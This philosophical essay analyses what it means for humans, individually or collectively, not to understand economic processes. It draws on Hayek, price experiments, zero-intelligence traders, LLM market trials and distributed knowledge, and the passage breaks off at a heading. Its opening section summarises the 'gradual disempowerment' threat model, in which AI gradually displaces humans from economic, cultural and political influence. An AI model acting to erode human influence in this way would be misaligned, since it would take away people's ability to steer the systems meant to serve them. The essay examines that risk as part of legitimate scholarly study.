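# Individual and Collective Human Incomprehension of Economic Processes

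## The argument, the reply, and three claims about not understanding

The sentence "nobody understands the economy any more" can mean three things. It can mean that no one person understands the whole economy, even if people collectively do. It can mean that some part of the economy has become a mystery to everyone, including experts. Or it can mean that machines now do the work and humans no longer take part in it, which has little to do with understanding.

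If she only means that no one person understands the whole, the words "any more" are out of place, because that kind of ignorance is at least as old as modern commerce. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that the number of people who had helped to supply an ordinary day-labourer's comforts "exceeds all computation". The philosopher Eric Schliesser quotes the passage in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* as an early description of a process that nobody can follow from end to end. He contrasts it with Smith's more famous pin factory, where part of the production happens under one roof and somebody can watch each step. The other two readings could describe something new, and it matters which of them people have in mind when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy.

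*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. It describes two mechanisms that make these systems serve people. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and cognition to function, which ties them to human preferences whether or not anybody intends it. A company that needs staff, for example, has to offer terms on which people will work. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both mechanisms weaken. Losing influence over one system can speed up its loss in the others, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose influence to a degree they could not in practice reverse. They count this as an existential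 catastrophe, even though it would come about through a long run of small improvements in AI.

The Hayekian reply, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that nobody has ever understood the economy, yet it has served people for centuries, so living inside systems that nobody comprehends need not be a disaster. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in pieces scattered among many people, and that prices let each of them act sensibly on what the others know. Humanity, he wrote, had "stumbled upon" the price system "without understanding it". Later writers have applied the idea to AI. Farrell and Shalizi, in their 2023 essay *Behold the AI shoggoth*, argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older relatives of large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots). Danzig, in *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets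 as Artificial Intelligences*, classes all three as inventions for processing information at speeds and in quantities beyond human capabilities. None of these writers was answering Kulveit and colleagues, but a reader can assemble the reply from their work.

Whether that is a good reply depends on the worry. Smith and Hayek address the fear that no individual can follow the economy, but someone who fears that humans will have no part in the economy can agree with everything Hayek wrote and still worry. Seeing which arguments answer which worries requires somewhat stricter definitions than everyday language provides.

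### Process, step, understanding, taking part

A process is a connected series of economic steps, such as everything that brings coffee to a shop. A step is one link in the series, with an input and an output. We can choose how finely to cut the series, so "shipping" can be one step or four hundred. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, faced the same difficulty in asking what scientists can know about their own computations. In his example, one reader of a mathematical proof counts a line as an essential part of the justification, and another finds it too trivial to list. Humphreys let the kind of process decide which elements are relevant. For economic processes, a reasonable rule of thumb is to cut wherever somebody could change one piece and leave the others as they are. Very fine cuts give silly results. If we cut a long computation into single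 additions, any schoolchild understands each of them, but perhaps nobody can say why the total comes out as it does.

To understand a step is to be able to say what it does, why it works, and what would change if someone altered it. The third requirement is the most demanding, and it has good support among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a family of views on which a person who understands something grasps how its parts depend on one another. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest, if at all. Knowing a fact requires less. A café owner may accept her roaster's word that the coffee is sour because the roast was too short, and still have no idea what a hotter drum would have done. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose account the encyclopedia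 reports, would say that the café owner believes the explanation but lacks control of it, since she cannot draw further conclusions from it.

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that a person may possess a correct explanation of a phenomenon and still not understand it, because she has not grasped what the explanation says. A manual nobody has read, or a printout nobody can follow, therefore adds nothing to what humans understand. The feeling of understanding adds nothing either. The encyclopedia cites the psychologist Frank Keil's work on people who think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. A company that asked its staff whether they understood their own procedures would presumably overestimate how many did.

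The word "say" in the definition is open to objection. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to articulate one's reasons, while Stephen Grimm thinks a person can understand something without being able to put it into words. The stricter rule is awkward because it implies that a roaster who stops the drum at the right moment by smell, but cannot explain how she knows, does not understand that step. If no chemist can explain it either, then no human understands it, and this could have been true of many crafts long before computers. But the looser rule looks worse for the present purpose. If operating something successfully were enough, anyone who got good results from a machine would count as understanding it, and "nobody understands" would describe hardly anything.

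A person takes part in a step if she does some of its work or makes a decision during it that affects the result. Designing the machinery beforehand does not count, since otherwise people would take part in everything machines do. Owning the business or drinking the coffee does not count either. Buying is a decision, so a customer takes part in a process that includes the sale, but not in one that ends with delivery to the shop. Anyone who claims that humans no longer take part in a process therefore has to specify where it ends.

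### The three claims

The letter *h* stands for any human and *s* for any step of some process. U(*h*, *s*) means "*h* understands *s*", and T(*h*, *s*) means "*h* takes part in *s*". The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ¬ means "not".

- The individual claim: no single person understands the whole process. In symbols, ¬∃*h* ∀*s* U(*h*, *s*), which is the same as ∀*h* ∃*s* ¬U(*h*, *s*).
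- The collective claim, in its simplest form: there is a step that no human understands. In symbols, ∃*s* ∀*h* ¬U(*h*, *s*).
- The absence claim: no human takes part in any step. In symbols, ∀*h* ∀*s* ¬T(*h*, *s*).

In its second form, the individual claim differs from the collective claim only in the order of "for every human" and "there is a step". The individual claim is that every human fails to understand some step, which can be a different step for each person, while the collective claim is that there is a single step nobody understands. This accounts for most of the difference between Hayek's observation and a more alarming one.

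The full collective claim is that some step, or the way the steps fit together, is beyond what humans understand even when they pool what they know. Its simplest form is that there is some step no single human understands, which is a little too simple. If two specialists each understand half of a step, the simplest form is true, yet they can explain the step together. 
Splitting the step in two would also remove the problem. If every step has its expert but nobody can explain how the steps affect one another, the simplest form is false, even though everyone is missing something important. The simplest form is still mostly adequate for working out what follows from what.

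Humphreys made much the same distinction within science. He noted that when mathematicians divide up a large piece of work, no one person understands all of it. He thought most computer simulations were different, because their computations are so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand them. He also distinguished what he called the hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science that machines partly carry out, from an automated scenario with no people in it, and expected the hybrid one to last for the near term. His view of simulations and his automated scenario closely resemble the collective claim and the absence claim, respectively.

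They are not quite the same, though. Humphreys was thinking of the individual operations inside a computation. The meteorologists who write a weather simulation cannot check every operation, but they can often say what the simulation does, why it works, and what would change if they altered one of its equations. If an electricity company treats "forecast tomorrow's weather" as one step in its planning, the meteorologists may well understand that step. So the collective claim can be false of a process even when nobody can check all of its operations.

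### Three people and three steps

Suppose a small coffee company has three employees, A, B and C, and a three-step process. It buys beans, roasts them, and decides how many bags to send to each shop.

| | Step 1: buying | Step 2: roasting | Step 3: allocating bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A understands it | yes | yes | no |
| B understands it | no | yes | yes |
| C understands it | yes | no | yes |

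Each row contains a "no", so nobody understands the whole process and the individual claim is true. The collective claim, in its simplest form, is false, because every step has somebody who understands it, as the "yes" in each column shows. A also understands both sides of the handover from buying to roasting, and B both sides of the handover from roasting to allocating. C can connect allocating back to buying, since what the shops sell decides what the company must order next. Hayek thought that markets work as a whole in a similar way, because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". It is less certain that three overlapping views amount to an understanding of the whole loop, since a small error that grew at each handover could puzzle all three people.

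Now suppose the company hands step 3 to a computer model that has learned its own rules from years of sales data, and nobody, including the people who built it, can explain why it sends forty bags to one shop and twelve to another. B's and C's entries in the last column change from "yes" to "no". That leaves no "yes" in the column, so the collective claim is now true. The individual claim was already true and stays true. A's row has not changed, and A might honestly say that the company has not become harder to understand.

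B and C can still say that step 3 allocates bags, but they can no longer say why the allocation works or what would happen to it if someone dropped last winter's sales from the data. Nothing in the example suggests that the company is doing badly, and the model may waste fewer beans than B and C ever did. The collective claim is about what people understand, and by itself it doesn't show how well the process serves anyone.

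Step 3 lost both the people who understood it and the people who did it. Either change could have happened without the other. If B had written down a fixed rule and a computer had applied it, nobody would take part in the step, but B would still understand it. If the company had bought the unexplained model but kept C on to adjust its figures each morning by guesswork, C would take part in a step that C did not understand. People who discuss automation with systems like these in mind tend to see the two changes happen together, so they can easily start treating them as one.

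### What follows from what

The collective claim implies the individual claim, because if there is a step that no human understands, then no human understands every step. The individual claim does not imply the collective one. Before the coffee company bought the model, nobody understood every step, but each step was understood by at least one person.

The absence claim implies neither of the others, as Charles Babbage's calculating engine shows. Schliesser recounts how, during the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony produced enormous mathematical tables by dividing the calculation among many human computers. Each needed to know only her own small step, while a leading mathematician surveyed the whole. Babbage modeled his engine on this arrangement, with wheels in place of the human computers, and a well-trained mathematician could in principle check every step. No human takes part in the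 engine's calculation, yet one person can understand all of it. So the absence claim is true of the engine, but the individual claim is false. The collective claim is also false, because it implies the individual claim.

The implication does not hold in the opposite direction either. A, B and C all worked in a process that none of them understood as a whole, and people still worked on two of the three steps after the unexplained model arrived. Three claims that can each be true or false give eight combinations. Logic rules out only the two in which the collective claim is true and the individual claim is false. A sentence like "nobody understands the economy any more" does not distinguish between the remaining six.

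Setting the individual claim aside, one can arrange the possibilities in a table with an example in each cell.

| | Each step has somebody who understands it | At least one step has nobody who understands it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans take part | Prony's tables, with many human computers and a mathematician who surveyed the whole | The coffee company after the unexplained model took over the allocation |
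| No human takes part | The calculation inside Babbage's engine | An imaginary trading firm with no staff, whose models buy and sell for reasons that nobody can explain |

Both columns group together cases that differ. Prony's project and the original coffee company belong in the same cell, although one mathematician could survey all of Prony's work and nobody could survey all of the company's. The rows are even cruder. The absence claim as stated describes an extreme, with no human in any step, whereas a process that is losing its people will usually lose them one step at a time and may never lose all of them. Kulveit and colleagues are at least as concerned with the movement from the upper row towards the lower one as with reaching the lower row.

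### Does not understand, and could not

All of these claims are about what people do understand at a given time. Stronger claims are about what people could understand, and writers move too freely between the two kinds.

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to her if it is impossible, given her nature, for her to know them all. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro explains that ordinary opacity depends on a person's state of knowledge, so a process that is opaque to her this year may be transparent to her next year, or to her colleague now. Ordinary opacity also comes in degrees. Each employee in the coffee company was missing one step of three, while Smith's day-labourer was missing nearly all of the steps behind his coat, and the individual claim is equally true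 in both cases. Essential opacity depends on the person's capacities, which San Pedro assumes to be fixed, and these set a minimum level of opacity that no amount of study can reduce.

A process can be essentially opaque to every human being without the collective claim being true of it. A process is essentially opaque if nobody could know all of its elements. Growing, shipping, insuring, roasting and selling coffee probably involve more than anyone could master in a lifetime, so the whole process is essentially opaque to each of us, but an ordinary person could learn any one part of it, and somebody has learned each part. The strong version of the collective claim requires a step, or a way in which the steps fit together, that humans could not understand even by dividing up the work.

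A case between "does not" and "could not" is likely to be common in business. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) describes opacity as the inability to survey the steps of a process in time for the person who has to decide. It leaves open how far such opacity comes from physical reality and how far it comes merely from weighing costs against benefits. Suppose that an engineer could explain one morning's allocation of coffee after six weeks of analysis, but the vans leave at five o'clock. The step might as well be inexplicable to the manager on duty, although a regulator who investigates the following year could still use the explanation.

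The evidence needed is also different. One person who can explain a step refutes the claim that nobody understands it. The claim that nobody *could* understand it is much harder to establish, because we would also expect failed attempts if people had not tried for very long, or if nobody had paid them to try. It seems fair to ask anyone who makes the stronger claim about a particular AI system what evidence they have beyond the lack of an explanation so far.

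### Participants and onlookers

So far, *h* has stood for any human being, whether or not she takes part in the process. This matters for the Hayekian reply because Hayek was mostly writing about people who do take part. He observed that the people whom prices guide "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". A manufacturer who uses less tin because its price has risen need not know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. But an economist observing the market can explain why a shortage raises the price and why a higher price leads people to economise, and Hayek does so in the same essay. So he does not show that nobody understands how a market works.

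The onlooker understands the general mechanism but knows almost none of the particulars. Hayek sharply criticized economists who forgot this. He thought that economists who modeled an economy as if a single mind had all the facts assumed the problem away. An economist can say what a shortage of tin will do without knowing which workshop will switch to which substitute. The owner of a workshop knows which substitute it will use, but perhaps not much else about the process.

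Restricting *h* to participants would also make the absence claim imply the other two. If no human takes part in a process, then no human participant understands it, simply because there are none. A person who thinks of understanding as something that workers and managers have may feel that an economy without human workers is automatically beyond human understanding. The inference fails when *h* covers everybody. Babbage's mathematician took no part in the engine's calculations and could still follow every one of them, although following a calculation would not by itself have let him change its result.

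## How a market works when no single person understands it

Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* during a long dispute about central planning. Twenty-five years earlier, the economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that a society with an extensive division of labour could not do without prices, and socialist economists had been trying to show how a planning board might manage. Hayek asked where the board would get its knowledge. He granted that a committee of experts could command the best scientific knowledge, if the right experts could be chosen. But a great deal of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows of surplus stock in a warehouse. Hayek also gives the example of a shipper who earns his living by knowing which tramp steamers have empty space.

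Facts like these go out of date quickly, and statistics tend to leave them out. A count of a country's idle machines lumps together machines that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot have to decide. But they know little beyond their own surroundings, and almost anything that happens in the world could affect what a manufacturer ought to do. Hayek's answer was that the manufacturer needs to know only how much harder or easier it has become to get the things he uses, compared with the alternatives, and that he can learn this from their prices.

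### A shortage of tin

Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose four workshops can each use one tonne of tin a month. A tonne is worth $30,000 to the first workshop, $26,000 to the second, $22,000 to the third and $18,000 to the fourth. These values depend on what each workshop would do without tin. The first might make solder and have no good substitute, while the fourth might make toys and could switch to plastic cheaply.

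The mines supply three tonnes of tin a month. At a price of 20, the first three workshops buy a tonne each and the fourth does without. When a mine floods, the supply falls to two tonnes. At 20, three workshops still want tin, so a dealer with two tonnes and three customers finds he can ask for more. Once the price passes 22, the third workshop stops buying. At 24, say, the first two workshops buy the two tonnes, and supply matches demand again.

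The manager of the third workshop has never heard of the flood. The price is 24 and the tin is worth 22 to her, so she goes without, which leaves it to the workshops where it is worth more. The two remaining tonnes are worth 56 to the people who use them, compared with 48 if the mine had simply cut off its first customer. The manager needed only her own value and the price to make her decision. A planner could also have found the best allocation, but he would have needed all four values, and would have needed them again whenever one changed.

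Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause of the shortage does not matter. To see why in the figures, suppose that no mine floods, but a fifth workshop opens that values a tonne at 28.

| | Before | A mine floods | A fifth workshop opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes for sale | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| What a tonne is worth to each workshop | 30, 26, 22, 18 | 30, 26, 22, 18 | 30, 28, 26, 22, 18 |
| Workshops that buy | 30, 26, 22 | 30, 26 | 30, 28, 26 |
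| Prices at which demand equals supply | 18 to 22 | 22 to 26 | 22 to 26 |

A flood or a new competitor pushes the price of tin into the same range, and the workshop that values tin at 22 stops buying. Its manager cannot tell from the price which event occurred, and she does not need to know.

The change then spreads to other materials. If she replaces the tin with aluminium, aluminium becomes slightly more expensive, and some of its users look for substitutes too. Hayek imagined tens of thousands of people using tin more sparingly while perhaps a handful knew the reason. He claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that everyone would adjust perfectly, and he noted that the mechanism works less well when prices are slow to move. He thought that even a single mind with all the facts would attach a number to each resource, because it could not retrace every connection in the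 economy each time something small changed.

### What somebody has to know

The managers can be ignorant of almost everything, but the market adjusts only if somebody notices that the mine will ship less and somebody at each workshop knows what a tonne of tin is worth there, including whether aluminium would do instead. Hayek included these conditions in his example. The effect spreads "if only some of them know directly of the new demand" and move resources towards it, and if others notice the resulting gap and fill it from elsewhere.

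Hayek also wrote that goods keep flowing because people act on what they notice and make new arrangements every day, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". He disagreed with economists who were inclined to explain the stability of the whole by the law of large numbers, as if millions of random disturbances cancelled out.

A second assumption is that what different people know overlaps. The tin dealer knows something about both the mine and the workshops. If no dealer both bought from the flooded mine and sold to the other mines' customers, prices would rise for some workshops but not for others, and the tin would not go where it was worth most.

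The third assumption is that people have purposes. Without them, the values in the table would measure nothing. Hayek defined the economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A tonne of tin is worth 30 to the solder-maker because customers want things that need solder, and the customers judge how much they want them. The price reflects those judgements imperfectly, because a person with little money hardly affects it, however badly she needs something.

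So Hayek asserts the individual claim but relies on somebody's knowledge at each point. This does not quite amount to denying the collective claim, because much of that knowledge is of facts, such as where the empty ships are, and knowing a fact is less than understanding a step. Some of it may also be a knack, like the coffee roaster's, that nobody can explain. This would not have troubled Hayek, who thought that people constantly rely on rules they do not understand. But he gives no example of a market that works although nobody on the spot knows the relevant facts, and no reason to expect that one would.

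### Pencils and principles

Leonard Read, an American advocate of free markets, made the claim about individual incomprehension famous in his 1958 essay "I, Pencil". The narrator is a pencil, which traces its ancestry from the cedar trees and the loggers' saws to the graphite mined in Ceylon and the ingredients of the eraser, and claims that no single person on earth knows how to make it. The head of the pencil company does not know how to mine graphite, and the miner does not know how to run a sawmill. People often retell the essay as proof that "nobody knows how to make a pencil", which sounds like a stronger claim. In Read's story, loggers know how to fell a cedar and factory workers know how to mix graphite with clay. Each person is ignorant of most of the steps, but for every step Read describes, there are people who know how to do it.

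Hayek later considered how much an outside observer can know about such a process. In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), he distinguished explaining the principle on which a complex order works from predicting its details. His main example of the first is Darwin's theory. A biologist can explain how natural selection produces new species but can't predict which species will exist in a million years. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge", Hayek compared the economist to a spectator at a ball game. If the spectator knew the state of every player's muscles, lungs and attention at each moment, he could predict the score. But he usually knows only the rules and something about the players, so he can say what kinds of things will happen but not who will win.

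The distinction is helpful for the collective claim because an economist who watches the tin market from outside does understand, in principle, how its steps fit together. Her predictions are modest, but they could be wrong. If the price of tin doubled and every workshop kept buying as before, she would have to look for another principle. To test such predictions properly, she would need to know what the tin was worth to each workshop, and in a real market nobody knows all of these values. Experimenters get around this by assigning the values themselves.

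### Smith's double auctions

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin had buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders realised only part of the possible gains. Vernon Smith instead used what economists call a double auction, in which buyers announce bids and sellers announce asks to everyone, and two people trade whenever one accepts the other's price. Smith (1962) divided his subjects at random into buyers and sellers and gave each buyer a card, hidden from the other traders, showing the highest price that buyer was willing to pay for one unit of a fictitious good. Each seller had a private minimum price.

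*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), a recent repetition of the experiment, reports the results of one of these markets. The theoretical equilibrium was six trades at $2.00, the price at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. Only the experimenter knew this, and no trader had the information to work it out. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average price rose from $1.80 to $2.03, and the spread of prices around the equilibrium fell from 11.8% to 3.5% of the equilibrium price.

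Two decades later Smith reviewed the evidence and named the prediction the "Hayek hypothesis". His 1982 article, reprinted as *Markets as Economizers of Information* (Smith, 1991), begins by complaining that economists had many theories but few rigorous ways to choose between them. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, restates the prediction that traders will realise a large share of the possible gains even if there are only a few of them, they set the prices themselves, they know little beyond their own preferences, and nobody directs the market from the centre. Smith compared this with two rival views, one that markets are efficient only when there are so many traders that none can influence the price, and the other that a few traders can be efficient, but only if they know supply and demand in advance. He concluded that the evidence was "consistent with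 the Hayek hypothesis" in all three double-auction environments that experimenters had studied (quoted in Al-Ubaydli and Boettke), and he wondered whether markets outside the laboratory would do as well.

The economist John List later tried something in between. He recruited dealers and collectors at a sports-memorabilia convention, kept the dealers at their own tables, and let the collectors walk around and bargain as usual. Only the good was artificial, with values and costs that List assigned, again privately. There were twelve buyers and twelve sellers, and the total gains were greatest if seven of each traded. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues calculated that the adults realised on average 90% of the possible gains, and 95% from the third round on. Children under 13 averaged 69%, although those with a lot of trading experience reached 89%.

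Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also report cases that fit the hypothesis less well. Villagers in rural Africa with little experience of markets realised smaller gains in double auctions, and their prices did not converge. Sellers who could meet privately to fix prices sometimes raised their own earnings but lowered the total. In a comparison with only one session of each kind, efficiency was lowest (82%) when the buyers and sellers were all experienced. The general result seems solid to me only in the sense that people who know very little about a market can often trade in it almost as well as an all-knowing planner could arrange.

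In all these tests, the experimenter supplied the values and costs. Smith explained that the experimenter promises to pay a buyer for the units she acquires, because otherwise she would have no more reason to buy than an investor would have to buy shares that carried no claim on the company. This method makes efficiency measurable, since the experimenter can compare the actual trades with the best possible ones, but it leaves out part of the process Hayek described. His manager had to find out that aluminium would do instead of tin, while Smith's buyer reads her value off a card. Hayek also thought that people discover how much they value things partly through competition itself, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues accordingly call the hypotheses they test "Smithian interpretations of Hayek". The experiments provide good evidence that a market can combine scattered knowledge once people have it,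 but much less evidence about how people acquire that knowledge.

### Traders that bid at random

If Smith's traders needed to know so little, perhaps they did not need to be clever either. After the stock-market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerised trading, Shyam Sunder began teaching a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that his students first traded by keyboard in a double auction with six buyers and six sellers. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon reached that range. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place. The programs' prices also reached the range, but were more erratic. The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote one.

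Gode and Sunder (1993) tested "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that had no memory and did not learn or try to maximise anything. A seller's program asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and its value. When twelve of these programs traded with one another, prices varied more than in the other two markets, but the traders realised around 99% of the possible gains, practically the same as the students had. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

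The tin workshops show how random bids can produce an orderly result. Suppose each workshop bids a random amount between zero and what a tonne is worth to it. The workshop with a value of 18 will outbid the one with a value of 30 in 30% of cases, and the tin will then be worth 12 less than it could have been. It will outbid the workshop with a value of 22 more often, in about 41% of cases, but the loss is then only 4. The larger mistake is therefore less likely than the smaller one. The sellers' asks prevent further mistakes, because no seller asks for less than its cost and a workshop with a low value can rarely bid enough to meet an ask. Sunder and Gode worked out a more general version for an extreme case in which one buyer and one seller ought to trade and any number of others ought not to. They found that expected efficiency never fell below about 80%.

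Gode and Sunder needed that mathematics because at first they did not believe their own result. They spent months looking for errors in the software and found many, but none that changed the outcome. No human took part in the trading, and Gode and Sunder could explain every step because they had written the single line that all the traders followed. Yet they could not at first explain how those steps added up to an efficient market, and probably no one else could have either. For those months, until they worked it out, the collective claim was arguably true of a process whose parts were almost trivially simple.

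Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat think economists have drawn the wrong lesson from the experiment. One of their objections is that the random traders' prices do not converge at all. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, their paper, reports a median standard deviation in prices of 8.53 in simulations of the random traders and 1.70 in sessions with human traders. They describe a grain exchange where the first buyer of the morning pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and the third $736, and so on every day. Nobody would say that prices in such a market had converged. Programs with a simple ability to learn which offers other traders tend to accept did far better than the random traders, with a median of 1.74.

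Gode and Sunder described the rule against loss-making bids as a budget constraint that the market imposes on its traders. Gjerstad and Shachat's other objection, which matters more here, is that real markets do not impose this rule. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than he has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to him, because nobody who runs a market knows that value. To enforce the rule, the organisers would have to question buyers about what the good is worth to them and take away any money they held beyond that amount. The rule is really an assumption that each trader knows what the good is worth to him and refuses to trade at a loss. The efficiency result depends heavily on this assumption, since random traders without the rule did not reach efficient outcomes.

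I find this second objection convincing about where the efficiency comes from, but it doesn't change the 99% figure. Sunder now writes that he assumes traders with "the judgment to avoid losses", though he maintains that this is a very weak form of rationality. I agree that it is weak, but it is also the one piece of local knowledge that Hayek's manager needs. The market may still get the tin to roughly the right workshops if she has no memory, cunning or interest in profit. But if she doesn't know that a tonne is worth 22 to her, her bids carry no information about where the tin should go.

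### Language models as traders

Struski and colleagues recently put large language models into the same kind of market. They used eleven buyers and eleven sellers and followed Smith's basic design, with values and costs between $0.75 and $3.25. In each market, all the traders were copies of one model. Each trader received its own limit, the best current bid and ask, the history of offers, and instructions to maximise profit. The experiment ran for five rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each model. The table compares the first round with the fifth.

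| Traders | Trades (equilibrium: 6) | Average price (equilibrium: $2.00) | Spread around equilibrium price | Share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human subjects | 5, then 6 | $1.80, then $2.03 | 11.8%, then 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, then 6.2 | $2.33, then $2.13 | 27.6%, then 11.7% | 79%, then 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, then 3.5 | $2.00, then $1.82 | 20.1%, then 15.6% | 47%, then 67% |
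| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, then 4.1 | $1.94, then $2.24 | 24.7%, then 28.1% | 83%, then 72% |

None of the models matched the human traders, mostly because of how they haggled, and the smallest came closest. The models tended to improve on the best offer by one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 rarely accepted a price until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Each round allowed at most 300 turns, so many ended before traders who could have gained from a deal had made one. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have helped, but add that a slow market wastes gains along the way.

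The markets differed in size and rules, so the percentages are not directly comparable and do not show that language models trade worse than random numbers. Still, random bidding might plausibly do well where shrewd bidding fails, because a program that bids at random will sooner or later bid generously, whereas a trader holding out for the most profit may never do so. Gode and Sunder's programs avoided losses but did not hold out for more, so their result does not guarantee that a double auction will be efficient with every kind of trader.

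Traders may hold out more for better terms when they know more about the other side. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports double auctions in which AI models traded as three buyers and three sellers, each submitting one final price. In one condition the traders learned only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, and in another they learned everyone's exact figures. With the exact figures, the share of possible gains realised fell from about 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7, and from 97% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The traders used what they knew about one another to demand better terms, and buyers ended up offering less than sellers were asking. Hayek admired how little people need to know to act sensibly in a market, and in this one-shot setting some of the models did better as a group when they knew less.

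That finding does not hold for every model or every kind of exchange. When Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents barter two resources through conversation, exact information raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72% to 86% of the maximum, while those of GPT-6 Sol fell from 98% to 91%. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) describes simulated double auctions in which language models did well at trading electricity between households. They completed more trades early on than programs that learned prices by trial and error, which needed the equivalent of about 40 days to catch up. It is too early to say that markets of language models generally work badly. The experiments do show that the same rules can give very different results with different traders, and that a researcher has to run a market to find out how well it works.

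Struski and colleagues could also explain less about their traders than Gode and Sunder could about theirs. They can describe what GPT-5.4 does when the gap between bid and ask is wide, but not why. Only Gemini's reasoning was visible, and it used more words about urgency when Gemini was about to close a deal and more about strategy when it was holding out. The researchers treat this as suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its decision.

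In both of these laboratory studies, the researchers gave the traders their values, much as Smith gave his subjects their cards. Erdogan and colleagues describe a trial in which the values were the participants' own. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a marketplace called Project Deal, in which about seventy people told AI agents what they wanted to buy or sell, what prices they hoped for, and how they wanted to negotiate. Without further input, the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the people met afterwards to hand over the goods.

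## How people understand together what none understands alone

A market can put scattered knowledge to use without anyone learning what the others know. The manager who stopped buying tin when the price reached 24 acted as if she had heard about the flooded mine, but she still knew nothing about it. The collective claim, however, is about what people understand when they pool what they know. To judge whether it is true of a process, we have to decide what counts as pooling and whether a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

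### Distributed knowledge

In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could deduce it by combining what they know, even if none of them knows it individually. In their example, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Neither of them knows whom Bob loves, but together they could deduce that it is Susan.

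Similarly, suppose A, who buys beans for the coffee company, hears that the port has closed (*p*). B, who roasts them, has counted the sacks and knows that if the port closes, the company will run out of beans by Friday (if *p*, then *q*). A doesn't know how many sacks are left and B hasn't heard about the port, so neither knows *q*.

In the model that Fagin and colleagues use, a person knows a fact if it is true in every situation she considers possible. People combine their knowledge by discarding every situation that at least one of them can rule out.

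| Situation | A considers it possible | B considers it possible | It remains after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port closed, beans run out | yes | yes | yes |
| Port closed, beans last | yes | no | no |
| Port open, beans run out | no | yes | no |
| Port open, beans last | no | yes | no |

The beans run out in the only situation that remains, so A and B have distributed knowledge of *q*. This is a weak condition. Everyone in the group knows *q* if A and B both know it, and someone knows *q* if at least one of them does. Whatever everyone knows, someone knows, and whatever someone knows is also distributed knowledge, but the beans example shows that neither inference works in reverse.

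Distributed knowledge is a weak condition partly because it doesn't require anybody to talk. Fagin and colleagues describe it as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. Nobody at the coffee company has that complete knowledge, so A and B could have distributed knowledge on Monday that the beans will run out and still be surprised when they do on Friday.

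The model also assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from their information. By this standard, anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption when they discuss a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. In the version with two muddy children, each child sees the mud on the other but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can tell if she is muddy herself. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has realised that if she were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. A child slow at this reasoning would have all the information she needed and still not know the answer.

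The puzzle also shows why it matters what people know about one another's knowledge. Without the father's announcement, he could repeat his question forever and the children would learn nothing from the answers. Both knew that somebody was muddy, but neither could be sure the other knew it. At the coffee company, if A does not know that B has counted the sacks, she will not think to ask him.

### Hayek's remark against Schumpeter

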